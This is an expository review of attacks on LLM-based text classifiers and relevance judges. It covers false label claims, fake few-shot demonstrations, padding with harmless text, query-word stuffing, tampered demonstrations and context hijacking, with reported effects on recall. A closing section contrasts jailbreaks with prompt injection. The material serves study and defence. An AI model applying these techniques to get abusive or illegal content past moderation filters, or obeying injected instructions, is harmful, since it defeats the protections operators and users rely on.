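Suppose a review complains that a film's plot makes no sense and its jokes aren't funny, then ends with a sentence describing the review as positive. Most people would be puzzled by the last sentence but would still judge the review by its complaints. An LLM classifier has no built-in way to ignore that sentence. In ordinary text, statements like this are usually true, so the model has probably learned that the word "positive" is likely to follow them.

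He and colleagues wrote five claims for each task, ranging from a hesitant statement to an order to give a certain label. The order is a prompt injection, but the other four only state something false. A single false statement reduced Llama's recall on negative film reviews from 0.953 to zero. On advertisements for illegal goods, one claim lowered recall by 0.611. Repeating it increased the drop to 0.789, though further repetition added little.

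When the claim came at the end of the text, a plain statement worked better than a hesitant or emphatic one. The researchers suggest that the classifier may treat an emphatic claim as a sign of manipulation, but they did not test this explanation.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The false-claim attack lowers recall by 0.692 for toxic comments and 0.789 for advertisements in the paper's main results, but by 0.622 and 0.955 in its discussion of defences. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

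### Text that resembles part of the prompt

A few-shot prompt gives labelled examples, then the unlabelled text to classify. Someone who submits a negative film review can imitate this pattern by adding the label "negative" after the review, followed by a short favourable review with no label. The negative review then looks like another example, and the favourable one looks like the text to classify. The model answers "positive", which is correct only for the added review.

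In the notation used earlier, the attacker submits the original text *x*, its correct label *y* and a harmless text *h* as a single item. The developer intends the prompt to have the structure on the left, but the model can treat it as the one on the right:

$$[\,t;\ D;\ (x,\, y,\, h)\,] \quad\longrightarrow\quad [\,t;\ D,\,(x, y);\ h\,]$$

Both versions contain the same words in the same order, and differ only in where the boundary between the demonstrations and the submitted text falls. The model has to infer that boundary from the pattern of the text.

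With this attack, Llama missed every text it had previously caught, on all three tasks. One false demonstration was enough, and it didn't have to use the same markers or label names as the real prompt. The researchers tried eight combinations of these for each task. On toxic comments, all eight eliminated every correct detection, and on film reviews, seven eliminated at least 99.8% of them. On advertisements, the share eliminated ranged from 17.9% to 100%, so the choice of combination mattered there, although the paper describes the attack as remarkably insensitive to it.

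The attack may have been easier because the classifier was instructed to give the category of "the last message", which is arguably the added review. An instruction that refers to the whole submission might work better, although marking where the submission begins and ends did not stop the attack by itself.

The type of model may also matter. The paper labels its Qwen and Mistral models "Instruct" but not Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the Llama model was the base version. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it could be especially likely to follow a pattern of texts and labels, whatever its source.

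### Harmless text around the passage

Padding a text with harmless material, as spammers did against early filters, can also work against an LLM classifier. He et al. placed each text among up to 64 harmless ones. With 16 harmless comments around each toxic one, Llama's recall fell from 0.884 to 0.052. Adding more than 16 did not strengthen the attack and sometimes weakened it. The researchers attribute this to the model's limited context window but did not test that explanation.

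A toxicity filter should flag a text if any part of it is abusive. Suppose a text has *n* passages, and $p_i$ is the probability that passage *i* is toxic. The filter could use the highest probability or the average:

$$p_{\text{any}} = \max_i\, p_i \qquad\qquad p_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Suppose a classifier assigns an abuse probability of 0.95 to one abusive comment and 0.05 to each of 16 harmless ones (invented numbers). The average is about 0.10, so the classifier would flag the text if it used the highest probability but not if it used the average. An LLM doesn't explicitly calculate either number, but Llama's labels changed as if the bulk of the text counted for more than its worst part.

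### Results on a larger model

Before the attacks, Llama's recall was 0.953 on negative film reviews, 0.884 on toxic comments and 0.957 on advertisements for illegal goods. DeepSeek's was 0.979, 0.840 and 0.748. The table shows how far each attack lowered these figures.

| Addition | Texts to detect | Drop in recall, Llama 3.1 8B | Drop in recall, DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about the label | Negative film reviews | 0.953 | 0.196 |
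| | Toxic comments | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| | Illegal advertisements | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Imitation of the prompt | Negative film reviews | 0.953 | 0.879 |
| | Toxic comments | 0.884 | 0.822 |
| | Illegal advertisements | 0.957 | 0.748 |
| Harmless text | Negative film reviews | 0.953 | 0.979 |
| | Toxic comments | 0.832 | 0.408 |
| | Illegal advertisements | 0.479 | 0.145 |

False claims affected DeepSeek and Llama similarly only on the advertisements, where each model lost about four fifths of its correct detections. With false claims added, DeepSeek still caught 78% of negative film reviews, whereas Llama caught none. On toxic comments, DeepSeek's recall fell only from 0.84 to 0.76. He and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect on DeepSeek as generally consistent with the effect on Llama.

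Imitating the prompt consistently eliminated between 90% and 100% of DeepSeek's correct detections. Adding harmless text eliminated all of them on film reviews, about half on toxic comments and a fifth on advertisements.

DeepSeek is much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, but the experiment doesn't show that size protected it from the false claims, because the two models also had different training and may have had different prompts. The paper says that DeepSeek did best without demonstrations, yet labels its baseline results as coming from 32 demonstrations. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on a related task, in which ten LLMs judged the quality of other models' answers. No model family resisted every attack, and stronger or reasoning-oriented models were not consistently harder to fool.

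### When a mixed text has no single correct label

Harmless text had its most dramatic effect when 16 favourable reviews surrounded each negative film review, which reduced both models' recall on the negative reviews to zero. This result is also the hardest to interpret, because the altered text is mostly favourable and the models were asked for the sentiment of the text. Many people would answer "positive", so the models may have been right.

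The drops on the toxicity and advertisement tasks are better evidence that the models were wrong. The toxicity instruction is to decide whether the text contains toxic language, so one abusive comment is enough, however much harmless material surrounds it. The same is true of advertisements, where the instruction is to decide whether the text involves promoting illegal goods or services.

Prompt imitation raises the same question for film reviews, because the submission then contains both a complaint and a favourable review. A website could reasonably label such a submission mixed, but neither model could choose that label. The toxicity results are again clearer, because adding a harmless comment doesn't make the first one acceptable.

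A shorter addition can also make a classifier mislabel a text. In *Semantic Stealth*, Roa, Mahbub and colleagues (2024) used open language models to write short passages, called adversarial patches, and added them to film reviews. The target was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that they had fine-tuned to recognise sentiment. Patches built from a model's gradients are often garbled, so a reader can spot them and a filter can reject them for their high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The patches in *Semantic Stealth* are grammatical and fit the surrounding review, but the method needs the classifier's confidence scores.

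Whether a patched review keeps its original label depends on what the patch is about. Suppose a reviewer calls a film slow and badly acted. If someone adds that the reviewer's sister adored the novel, the praise isn't for the film, so the review is still negative and a classifier that answers "positive" is wrong. If the added sentence praises the photography and the music, the review becomes more balanced, and some readers might call it positive. A success rate for patches therefore needs the same human check as a success rate for rewrites.

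### Finding harmful sentences in long texts

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, avoided this ambiguity by asking models to identify individual harmful sentences, so the correct answer for each sentence didn't depend on the surrounding text. They assembled texts from randomly selected sentences, some harmful and some not, and numbered them. Three open models with seven to eight billion parameters then had to list the numbers of the harmful sentences.

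When the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences and their lists became less accurate. The models still listed about as many sentences as there were harmful ones, but often chose the wrong ones. They found openly abusive sentences more easily than those that only implied something hateful or offensive.

This is good evidence that surrounding text makes harmful material harder for such models to find, even when they are told to find every instance. It doesn't show how often a filter would mislabel a whole text, since a model that finds nine out of ten harmful sentences has enough information to flag the text. The texts were also random collections of sentences, which could be easier or harder to search than a real discussion.

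Checking each sentence separately avoids the dilution but can cause many false alarms. When Llama 3 8B judged comments one at a time, it caught 98.4% of the toxic ones. However, it flagged 37.5% of all comments when only 10.8% were toxic. It therefore flagged about 30% of the harmless ones:

$$\frac{0.375 - 0.984 \times 0.108}{1 - 0.108} \approx 0.30$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, a filter that blocks any text with at least one flagged sentence would block about 97% of harmless ten-sentence texts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Labeling a whole text based on one passage therefore requires a classifier that very rarely flags harmless passages.

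### Query words in relevance labels

Search engine developers use LLMs to judge whether a passage answers a query, often on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Unlike in spam filtering, the correct label depends on two texts, so an obvious attack is to add the words of the query to the passage.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with human judges. The judges rated 33% of the passages relevant (a score of 2 or 3), while GPT-4 with the simplest of three prompts rated 53% relevant. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

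The researchers then inserted each query (a search for a film about chess, say) into a string of 100 random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these strings perfectly relevant. It made fewer such errors with the other two prompts, and the newer GPT-4o did well on this test.

Real but irrelevant passages misled the models more often, probably because a search engine had retrieved them for the same query, so they were already close to the subject. Most of GPT-4's errors on these passages were scores of 1, which means the passage is "related" but doesn't answer the query. If only scores of 2 and 3 count as relevant, most of these errors do not change the final label.

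False claims had less effect in this study than query words did. Alaofi and colleagues put a claim before each passage that the passage contained the exact answer, but every larger model except Command-R+ still gave all the random strings a score of 0. By contrast, false claims worked against Llama 3.1 8B, but those claims usually came at the end of a coherent text, and the models and prompts were different.

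Two later studies disagree about how much query words matter. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) added query words to random passages and scrambled text, and GPT-4o gave a perfect score in at most 0.2% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in at most 0.8%, but it rated 22.3% of scrambled passages at least highly relevant when the query words came at the end. The random passages came from a large general collection, so most of them were probably unrelated to the query.

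*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study, reports that an added query phrase increased the share of passages that the models overrated from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Translating the phrase into seven other languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Vietnamese, had a similar effect, with rates of 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS and 30% to 36% for Qwen. A filter that looks only for exact query words would miss the translated phrases.

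The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's text gives lower starting rates (19% and 23%) than its table, but both models overrated many passages even without an attack. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026) also found inflated relevance scores across different models, often with high confidence. An operator who has a person review only low-confidence labels would miss many of these errors.

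Unlike Alaofi and colleagues, Vo and colleagues found that an English instruction to the model was more effective than the query phrase. The instruction raised the rate to 69% for GPT-OSS and 54% for Qwen. These studies therefore don't show which kind of addition is generally more dangerous.

Tamber and Lin also reversed the test by adding one unrelated sentence to a passage that did answer the query. With the sentence at the beginning, GPT-4o gave 53.2% of the passages a perfect score of 3 and 97.9% a score of at least 2. Only the perfect scores are clearly too high, because the scale reserves 3 for a passage dedicated to the query. A score of 2 fits these passages, since the scale defines it as a passage that has some answer, possibly hidden among extraneous information.

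The unrelated sentence was a small part of most passages, so the rest of the text still largely determined the score. This helps spammers who hide advertisements in useful articles. Hateful sentences lowered the share of perfect scores more than other unrelated sentences of similar length did, but GPT-4o still gave a perfect score to 41.4% of the passages with a hateful sentence. A relevance score therefore can't replace a separate check for harmful content.

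Ordinary quality checks can miss these weaknesses. Alaofi and colleagues found that query words could mislead several models that agreed with human judges about as well as people agree with one another. With its simplest prompt, GPT-4 did well on overall agreement but was much more vulnerable to the query being added to random words than it was with other prompts.

### Why position matters

He and colleagues found that false claims worked better at the end of a text than at the beginning on all three tasks. They suggest that the tokens just before the answer influence it most. Because attention covers the whole prompt, this would be a learned tendency, not a fixed limit. The strength of the claim also had a different effect at the beginning, where more forceful claims tended to work better.

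Their tests with harmless text fit the same explanation. Putting the original passage first, which left harmless text just before the answer, worked at least as well as putting it in the middle or at the end. The relevance scores in Tamber and Lin's study also suggest that later text counted for more with GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave a perfect score to 53.2% of the passages with an unrelated sentence at the beginning, but to only 30.6% of those with one at the end. Llama 3.1 8B was less regular, with 22.6% at the beginning, 25.1% in the middle and 17.6% at the end.

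Ghorbanpour and Fraser found the opposite pattern. Their models generally found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of a text, and Llama 3 did worst with those in the last third. This may be because the models had to list sentence numbers in ascending order, so a model that ended its list too soon would miss the later ones. A classifier that gives one label for the whole text can't make that mistake.

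The position of the added text also affects whether people receive the message. He and colleagues argue that a text stays readable if the original comes first, because readers usually concentrate on the beginning. They did not test this with readers, and they leave studies of whether people notice the additions to future work. Readers might still understand a film review followed by 16 others, or they might take the whole text for spam.

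The effect of position differs between tasks and models, so a tester can't assume that one arrangement is the hardest. It is more reliable to place the same passage at the beginning, middle and end of the same surrounding text and report recall for each position.

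## Manipulated examples and irrelevant context in the prompt

An attacker who tampers with the demonstrations in a few-shot classifier's prompt may get it to label a complaint about a film "positive" without editing the complaint. Because the complaint is unchanged, its correct label is still "negative", and a tester doesn't have to check whether a rewrite changed the meaning. Tampering can also affect every review that the classifier processes with those demonstrations, whereas rewording a review affects only that review.

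### How demonstrations steer a label

If the prompt labels several favourable reviews "negative", the model may continue that reversed pattern for a new review. Correctly labelled examples can also bias the model towards one answer, because of their order or because one label is more common.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues measured these effects on GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They put four labelled film reviews in the prompt of the 2.7-billion-parameter version and tried every possible order. Changing only the order could raise accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. In another test, with two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

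Two biases help explain these results. Majority-label bias makes a model favor the most common label among the demonstrations, and recency bias makes it favor the label of the last ones. Recency bias can outweigh majority-label bias. When three quarters of the demonstrations were positive but the last was negative, GPT-3 answered "negative" almost 90% of the time, although only half of the test reviews were negative.

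Zhao and colleagues found that such biases usually shift the model's probabilities towards the same label for every text. With one prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews "positive". Requiring a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5 for that label would have raised accuracy to 94%, so the probabilities still separated positive reviews from negative ones.

A developer can estimate the shift by replacing the review with a text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, but after two demonstrations GPT-3 gave "positive" 0.618. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by dividing each label's probability by the one it gets for the empty text:

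$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid \text{"N/A"})}$$

Suppose a review gets 0.58 for "positive" and 0.42 for "negative" (invented numbers). The corrected scores are 0.58 ÷ 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 ÷ 0.382 = 1.10, so the label changes to "negative". With four demonstrations, this correction raised the small model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. It removes a general bias towards one label, but there is no reason to expect it to fix errors caused by demonstrations with wrong labels.

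The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was more stable on film reviews. Its accuracy averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between sets of four demonstrations, compared with 10.2 points for the small model. On news topics, its standard deviation was still 10.9 points. These are old models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Pecher and colleagues tested a much newer Llama model, and its results varied little between differently worded prompts once it had demonstrations, but they did not test the order of the demonstrations in that comparison.

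### Who could tamper with the demonstrations

Attackers can manipulate a prompt's examples more easily when a program selects them from material that users supply than when a developer writes them by hand and keeps them private. For instance, a website might let readers report toxic comments and use recent reports as examples. If nobody checks the reports, an attacker can report harmless comments as toxic or, where the site allows it, mark toxic ones as harmless.

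Checking each label would stop false reports but not selective ones. If a group of users correctly reports hundreds of comments as harmless, a program that samples the pool at random will then choose mostly harmless examples. If the model has a strong majority-label bias, the classifier will miss more toxic comments. The developer can prevent this by choosing a fixed number of examples from each class.

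Some programs choose the labelled examples for the prompt that most resemble the incoming text. An attacker who knows this could plant an example that resembles a message they plan to send later. The planted example would appear mainly in prompts for that message and similar ones, so a test on randomly chosen texts could easily miss it.

These routes are plausible, but the studies of manipulated demonstrations below assume the attacker already has access. They measure how much damage the attacker could do. The likelihood of an attack depends on how a particular website collects its examples. Developers can also use demonstrations to protect the classifier, by adding altered texts with correct labels.

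### Spreading edits across several demonstrations

In *BAM-ICL* (2025), Chu, Zhao and colleagues consider an attacker who can edit the texts of the demonstrations but not their labels. The demonstrations arrive one at a time, and the attacker can edit only the current one. To keep the changes small, a total budget for all demonstrations limits how far their embeddings can move. Some positions in the prompt influence the answer more than others, which is a reason not to divide the budget evenly.

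BAM-ICL therefore begins with practice prompts from the same kind of task. It adjusts all of their demonstrations together, using the model's gradients to find changes that increase the error on the text to be classified. It then measures how much of the change went to each position. If $e_i$ is the original embedding of demonstration *i* and $\delta_i$ is the change to it, that position's share of the budget is

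$$\gamma_i = \frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert / \lVert e_i\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert\delta_j\rVert / \lVert e_j\rVert}$$

During the real attack, the program limits how much it changes each new demonstration, using the share it learned for that position. It again uses gradients to find a harmful change within that limit, then searches for real words whose embeddings are close to the altered ones. In the main tests, it could change up to three tokens in each demonstration.

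Chu and colleagues compared this with dividing the budget evenly and with an attack that edits all the demonstrations at once. The table shows the attack success rates with 12 demonstrations on the smallest and largest of four models from OPT, Meta's family of open models.

| Texts | Model | Even budget | BAM-ICL | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | OPT-1.3B | 41.55% | 52.71% | 74.66% |
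| | OPT-30B | 31.89% | 42.14% | 62.33% |
| News topics | OPT-1.3B | 22.74% | 30.66% | 43.25% |
| | OPT-30B | 18.90% | 25.30% | 37.45% |
| Offensive tweets | OPT-1.3B | 31.61% | 40.98% | 57.41% |
| | OPT-30B | 25.40% | 33.49% | 48.14% |

The learned budget helped in every case, but editing all the demonstrations together worked much better. On film reviews with OPT-1.3B, BAM-ICL closed about a third of the gap between dividing the budget evenly and the unrestricted attack. It is therefore mainly useful to an attacker who must make edits before seeing the whole prompt, which someone with access to a stored list of examples doesn't have to do.

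The number of edits mattered more than how the program distributed them. In a separate test with four demonstrations and OPT-1.3B, BAM-ICL succeeded on 48.12% of film reviews when it changed the most tokens, but on 10.03% when it changed the fewest. With the fewest changes, dividing the edits evenly succeeded on 7.98%, and with eight demonstrations it did slightly better than BAM-ICL (10.67% against 10.31%).

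Chu and colleagues define the success rate as the share of manipulated demonstrations that produce the intended behaviour. This definition leaves it unclear whether texts that the model already misclassified count. They also tested whether a learned budget works on a second model, and report success rates of 93% and 99% for OPT on film reviews with three changed tokens. They do not explain why these rates are so much higher than those in the main results.

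Chu and colleagues call the attack black-box, but both stages calculate gradients, which requires a model's weights. An attacker without the target's weights would have to build the demonstrations on a substitute model and hope they also work on the target. This seems feasible, because success fell by only 5.7 to 12.7 points when Chu and colleagues moved demonstrations built on OPT-1.3B to a Llama 2 model.

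The published examples also raise doubts about how subtle the attack is. In one demonstration labelled "negative", the attack changed the description of a film from "excruciatingly unfunny" to "wonderfully hilarious" but kept the label. In the same prompt, it changed a "stirring, funny" film to a "dreadful, tragic" one that was still labelled "positive". The model then labelled a favourable sentence "negative", following the pattern in the altered demonstrations. Chu and colleagues selected these examples as illustrations, so we cannot tell from them how many of the successful edits reverse the meaning.

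When an edit reverses a text's meaning, it produces a mislabelled example, which someone who could submit false labels could create without BAM-ICL. The attack is useful in the narrower case where someone can edit a text after a moderator has approved its label. Chu and colleagues support their claim of stealth with perplexity and embedding similarity, but neither measure reliably detects a reversed opinion. A person who read the 12 demonstrations would probably notice the reversal, but if a program chooses new demonstrations for every text, nobody may read them.

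A test of these attacks should include prompts that differ from the clean prompt only in their demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues' test did, because comparing the two then isolates the effect of the altered demonstrations.

### Why accurate examples can mislead

Demonstrations can cause errors even if every text is genuine and every label is correct. Suppose a classifier has to label the negative review "A slow film with little reward", and its prompt contains many copies of "A slow film with some reward", correctly labelled "positive". The two reviews differ by only one word, so the model may copy the "positive" label even though that word changes the sentiment.

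Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this effect, called context hijacking, in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*. They illustrate it with GPT-2, a model from 2019. All versions correctly completed a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport with "tennis", but the answer changed to "basketball" after the researchers added enough copies of a statement that he is not good at basketball. This took two copies for the 12-layer version, eight for the 24-layer version and 11 for the 36-layer version.

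To explain why depth might help, Li and colleagues analyse a much simpler model. Each text becomes a list of *d* random numbers, *x*, and a hidden list of numbers, *w\**, determines its correct label:

$$y = \text{sign}(\langle w^*, x\rangle)$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The label is +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. In training, every prompt contains *n* correctly labelled examples, and the hidden rule varies from prompt to prompt around an average rule. A trained model can therefore use both the average rule it learned in training and the examples in the prompt.

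The attack changes a copy of the text to be classified just enough to cross the boundary between the classes, so that the opposite label is correct for the copy. It then puts *N* copies of this altered text in the prompt. The repeated example pushes the model towards the wrong answer for the original text, against its memory of the average rule, which favours the right answer.

Li and colleagues use linear transformers, which consist only of simplified attention layers. They prove that each layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a rule to reduce its errors on a set of examples. A model with *L* layers can therefore make *L* adjustments to the rule it remembers. If *w* is the current rule and *α* the step size, the repeated example $x_h$ with label $y_h$ changes the rule at each layer by

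$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha N\,(\langle w, x_h\rangle - y_h)\,x_h$$

The difference in brackets is the gap between the rule's current output for the repeated example and that example's label. Each layer closes part of the gap, which also pulls the similar text towards the wrong label. Li and colleagues show that the best step size is roughly 1/(*nL*), so deeper models take smaller steps. The squared length of $x_h$ is about *d*. If one ignores constants and logarithmic factors, the share of the gap that remains after all the layers is

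$$\left(1 - \frac{Nd}{nL}\right)^L$$

The same expression appears in their upper limit on the error rate, which falls as this share rises. If *Nd*/*n* is 0.5, a model with one layer closes 50% of the gap in a single step. With two layers, the first step closes 25% of the gap and the second closes 25% of what is left, for a total of about 44%. With eight layers, the total is about 40%. Smaller steps do less damage in total because each step after the first starts from a smaller gap.

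In this formula, adding layers soon brings little further benefit, since even an unlimited number would close only about 39% of the gap. Training on longer prompts has a larger effect. Doubling *n* reduces *Nd*/*n* to 0.25, and a one-layer model then closes only 25% of the gap. The formula also shows why a few misleading examples do little harm to a model that has learned to draw on many.

Li and colleagues trained linear transformers on artificial data and found the same pattern. Accuracy fell towards 50% as they added copies of the misleading example, but fell more slowly in deeper models and in those trained with longer prompts. In the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, they say that real-world experiments also support their findings.

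The proof does not establish that deeper LLMs are safer, because real models have components that linear transformers lack, and the text they process is not a list of independent random numbers. The analysis also assumes that training has found the best step size and starting rule. The GPT-2 comparison can't isolate the effect of depth, because the deeper models are also wider and have more parameters. Larger OPT models resisted BAM-ICL better, but Liu and colleagues found that larger models are not reliably more robust, so depth is a poor basis for choosing a classifier.

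The theory gives a better reason to check how demonstrations are chosen. A program that retrieves the labelled examples most similar to the new text may return many that belong to the other class. An operator who checks only whether the labels are correct would miss this problem.

### Irrelevant context with no attacker

A prompt may also contain material that has nothing to do with the label, such as an earlier discussion in a moderation prompt or pages of unrelated text in a document classifier's input. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested whether such material affects a model's answers even when nobody has designed it to mislead.

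The researchers made up words from random letters, used a frequency check to remove any that too closely resembled common English words, and joined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. They put one context at a time before questions from four benchmarks, including science and general-knowledge tests. They asked eight models each question 20 times without added context and twice with each of the ten contexts, for 20 answers in each condition.

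For question *i*, let $s_{i0}$ be the probability of a correct answer without added context and $s_{ij}$ the probability with context *j*. With *M* contexts, the average change for that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

A negative value means that the meaningless words made a correct answer less likely. Instability is the average size of these changes over all *N* questions, regardless of direction:

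$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that the context harmed most. If *B* is that group and *m* the number of questions in it,

$$\text{Worst-tail degradation} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in B}\Delta_i$$

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels ten film reviews, many times each. Adding an irrelevant discussion to the prompt raises its accuracy on one review from 50% to 90%, lowers it on another from 90% to 50%, and leaves the other eight unchanged. Average accuracy stays the same, but instability is 8 points and worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

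Some change would appear even if context had no effect, because the models' answers vary between attempts. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance change by drawing both sets of answers from the attempts without context, then subtracted it from the measured change. The correction matters a lot for the 10% of questions with the largest losses, because selecting them also selects questions whose scores fell by chance. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-5.5's uncorrected loss in this group was 28.9 points, of which chance explained 16.8.

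The table gives the corrected results for GPQA, in percentage points except for accuracy. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as possible.

| Model | Accuracy without context | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
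| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Across all four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected 10% of questions fell by up to 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3's average fell by at most 3.6 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected 10% fell by up to 53.2. For both models, gains on some questions largely offset losses on others. GPQA had only 190 questions, so its worst-affected 10% contains 19 and the exact figures are uncertain. A second method, which used one set of answers to choose the worst-affected questions and another to measure the losses, gave losses of 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral.

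On the broader MMLU-Pro test, a question that became harder for one model when context was added was no more likely to become harder for another (the correlation between models' changes averaged 0.00). An operator therefore can't learn which texts are at risk by testing another company's model. Questions that GPT-5.4 had answered inconsistently without context tended to change more, but the inconsistency didn't predict whether they became easier or harder.

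Realistic context had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random web pages, random tokens and a history of 20 unrelated questions with answers. The question-and-answer history caused the most instability, possibly because it resembled the task. Even ten tokens of meaningless words changed some answers. As the context got longer, GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100.

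When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step through MMLU-Pro questions, its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Further training sometimes increased the degradation. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 12B was 20 points more accurate than the base version on the older MMLU test, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base version. Part of that gap may exist because the base version was less accurate to begin with and had less room to get worse.

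### From answering questions to classifying texts

All four benchmarks test question answering, so applying these results to spam or toxicity filters is an inference. It is plausible because two of the benchmarks require the model to choose from a list of answers, much as a classifier chooses a label, and many classifiers also answer without reasoning first.

However, the tasks are prone to different errors. Zhang and colleagues had a language model examine the questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the new errors were mistakes in calculation, and on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, 96.0% were wrong facts. Deciding whether a film review is favourable rarely requires arithmetic or obscure knowledge. Classifications of clear reviews may therefore be much more stable than answers to these questions, and most of the changes may occur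 in sarcastic or borderline reviews.

The metrics could also understate what an attacker could achieve. Each question's change is an average over ten contexts, so contexts that help can offset one that does serious harm. An attacker who can influence the context would look for the most harmful one. Tests with random words measure how much a model varies without such a search.

An operator can measure this by classifying a fixed set of texts several times, with and without the kind of context the live system supplies. The operator should compare the results text by text and class by class, because overall accuracy can stay the same while more toxic comments get through.

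## How attacks on classifiers differ from attacks on chat behaviour

The attacks described so far all aim for a wrong label. Much of the research on attacking language models instead studies how people get a chatbot to say or do something that its developer has ruled out. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, note that an earlier survey mostly covered attacks on text classifiers, whereas theirs concentrates on chat models such as ChatGPT. Some defences from the chatbot research also help classifiers, but others address a problem that classifiers don't have.

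### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection makes a model obey text that it should only process. In OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues distinguish the two by their targets. A jailbreak targets the model's trained safety behaviour and often contradicts nothing earlier in the conversation. A prompt injection targets an application built on the model and conflicts with the application developer's instructions. For example, an email assistant might process an email that contains an order to forward the whole inbox, and obey it.

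An attack on a classifier doesn't need to give the model an instruction or make it produce forbidden output. For example, politely rewording a complaint about a film can lead the model to label it "positive", which is a permitted output.

| | Attack on a classifier | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | A wrong label from a fixed list | An answer or action of the attacker's choice | Output that the model should refuse to give |
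| How a tester scores it | Compares the label with the correct one | Checks whether the model followed the injected instruction | Judges whether the reply is harmful |
| What the text must do besides affecting the model | Convey its message to people | Often nothing, though people may notice it | Nothing |
| What the attacker sees | A label, a missing post, or nothing | Depends on the application | The reply |

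### Scoring a label and judging harm

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that attacks on chatbots are harder to define and measure than attacks on classifiers. A tester can count a classifier's errors on a fixed set of texts, and an error such as labelling a plainly hostile review "positive" is obvious. With a chatbot, someone has to decide whether each reply is harmful, and there is no formal definition of harm. Suppose a film website tells its chatbot not to reveal endings, and a user gets it to give a hint. People may disagree about whether the hint reveals the ending.

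Researchers often have another LLM judge the chatbot's replies. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when it is harmless. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the two models miss the same things.

Researchers also set different limits on the attacker in the two fields. They restrict how much an attacker may change an image, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack on an image classifier. For chatbots, they usually allow any prompt, because there are replies a chatbot should never give. This makes it unclear which attacks are worth counting. Rando and colleagues note, for example, that getting a model to repeat harmful text supplied by the user does not reveal a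 meaningful new weakness.

The contrast between attacks on classifiers and attacks on chat behaviour is less sharp for text classifiers than for image classifiers. A tester can limit how much each pixel changes, but no similar limit on word changes guarantees that a review keeps its meaning. Scoring a text classifier is therefore easy only after people have agreed on the correct label for the altered text.

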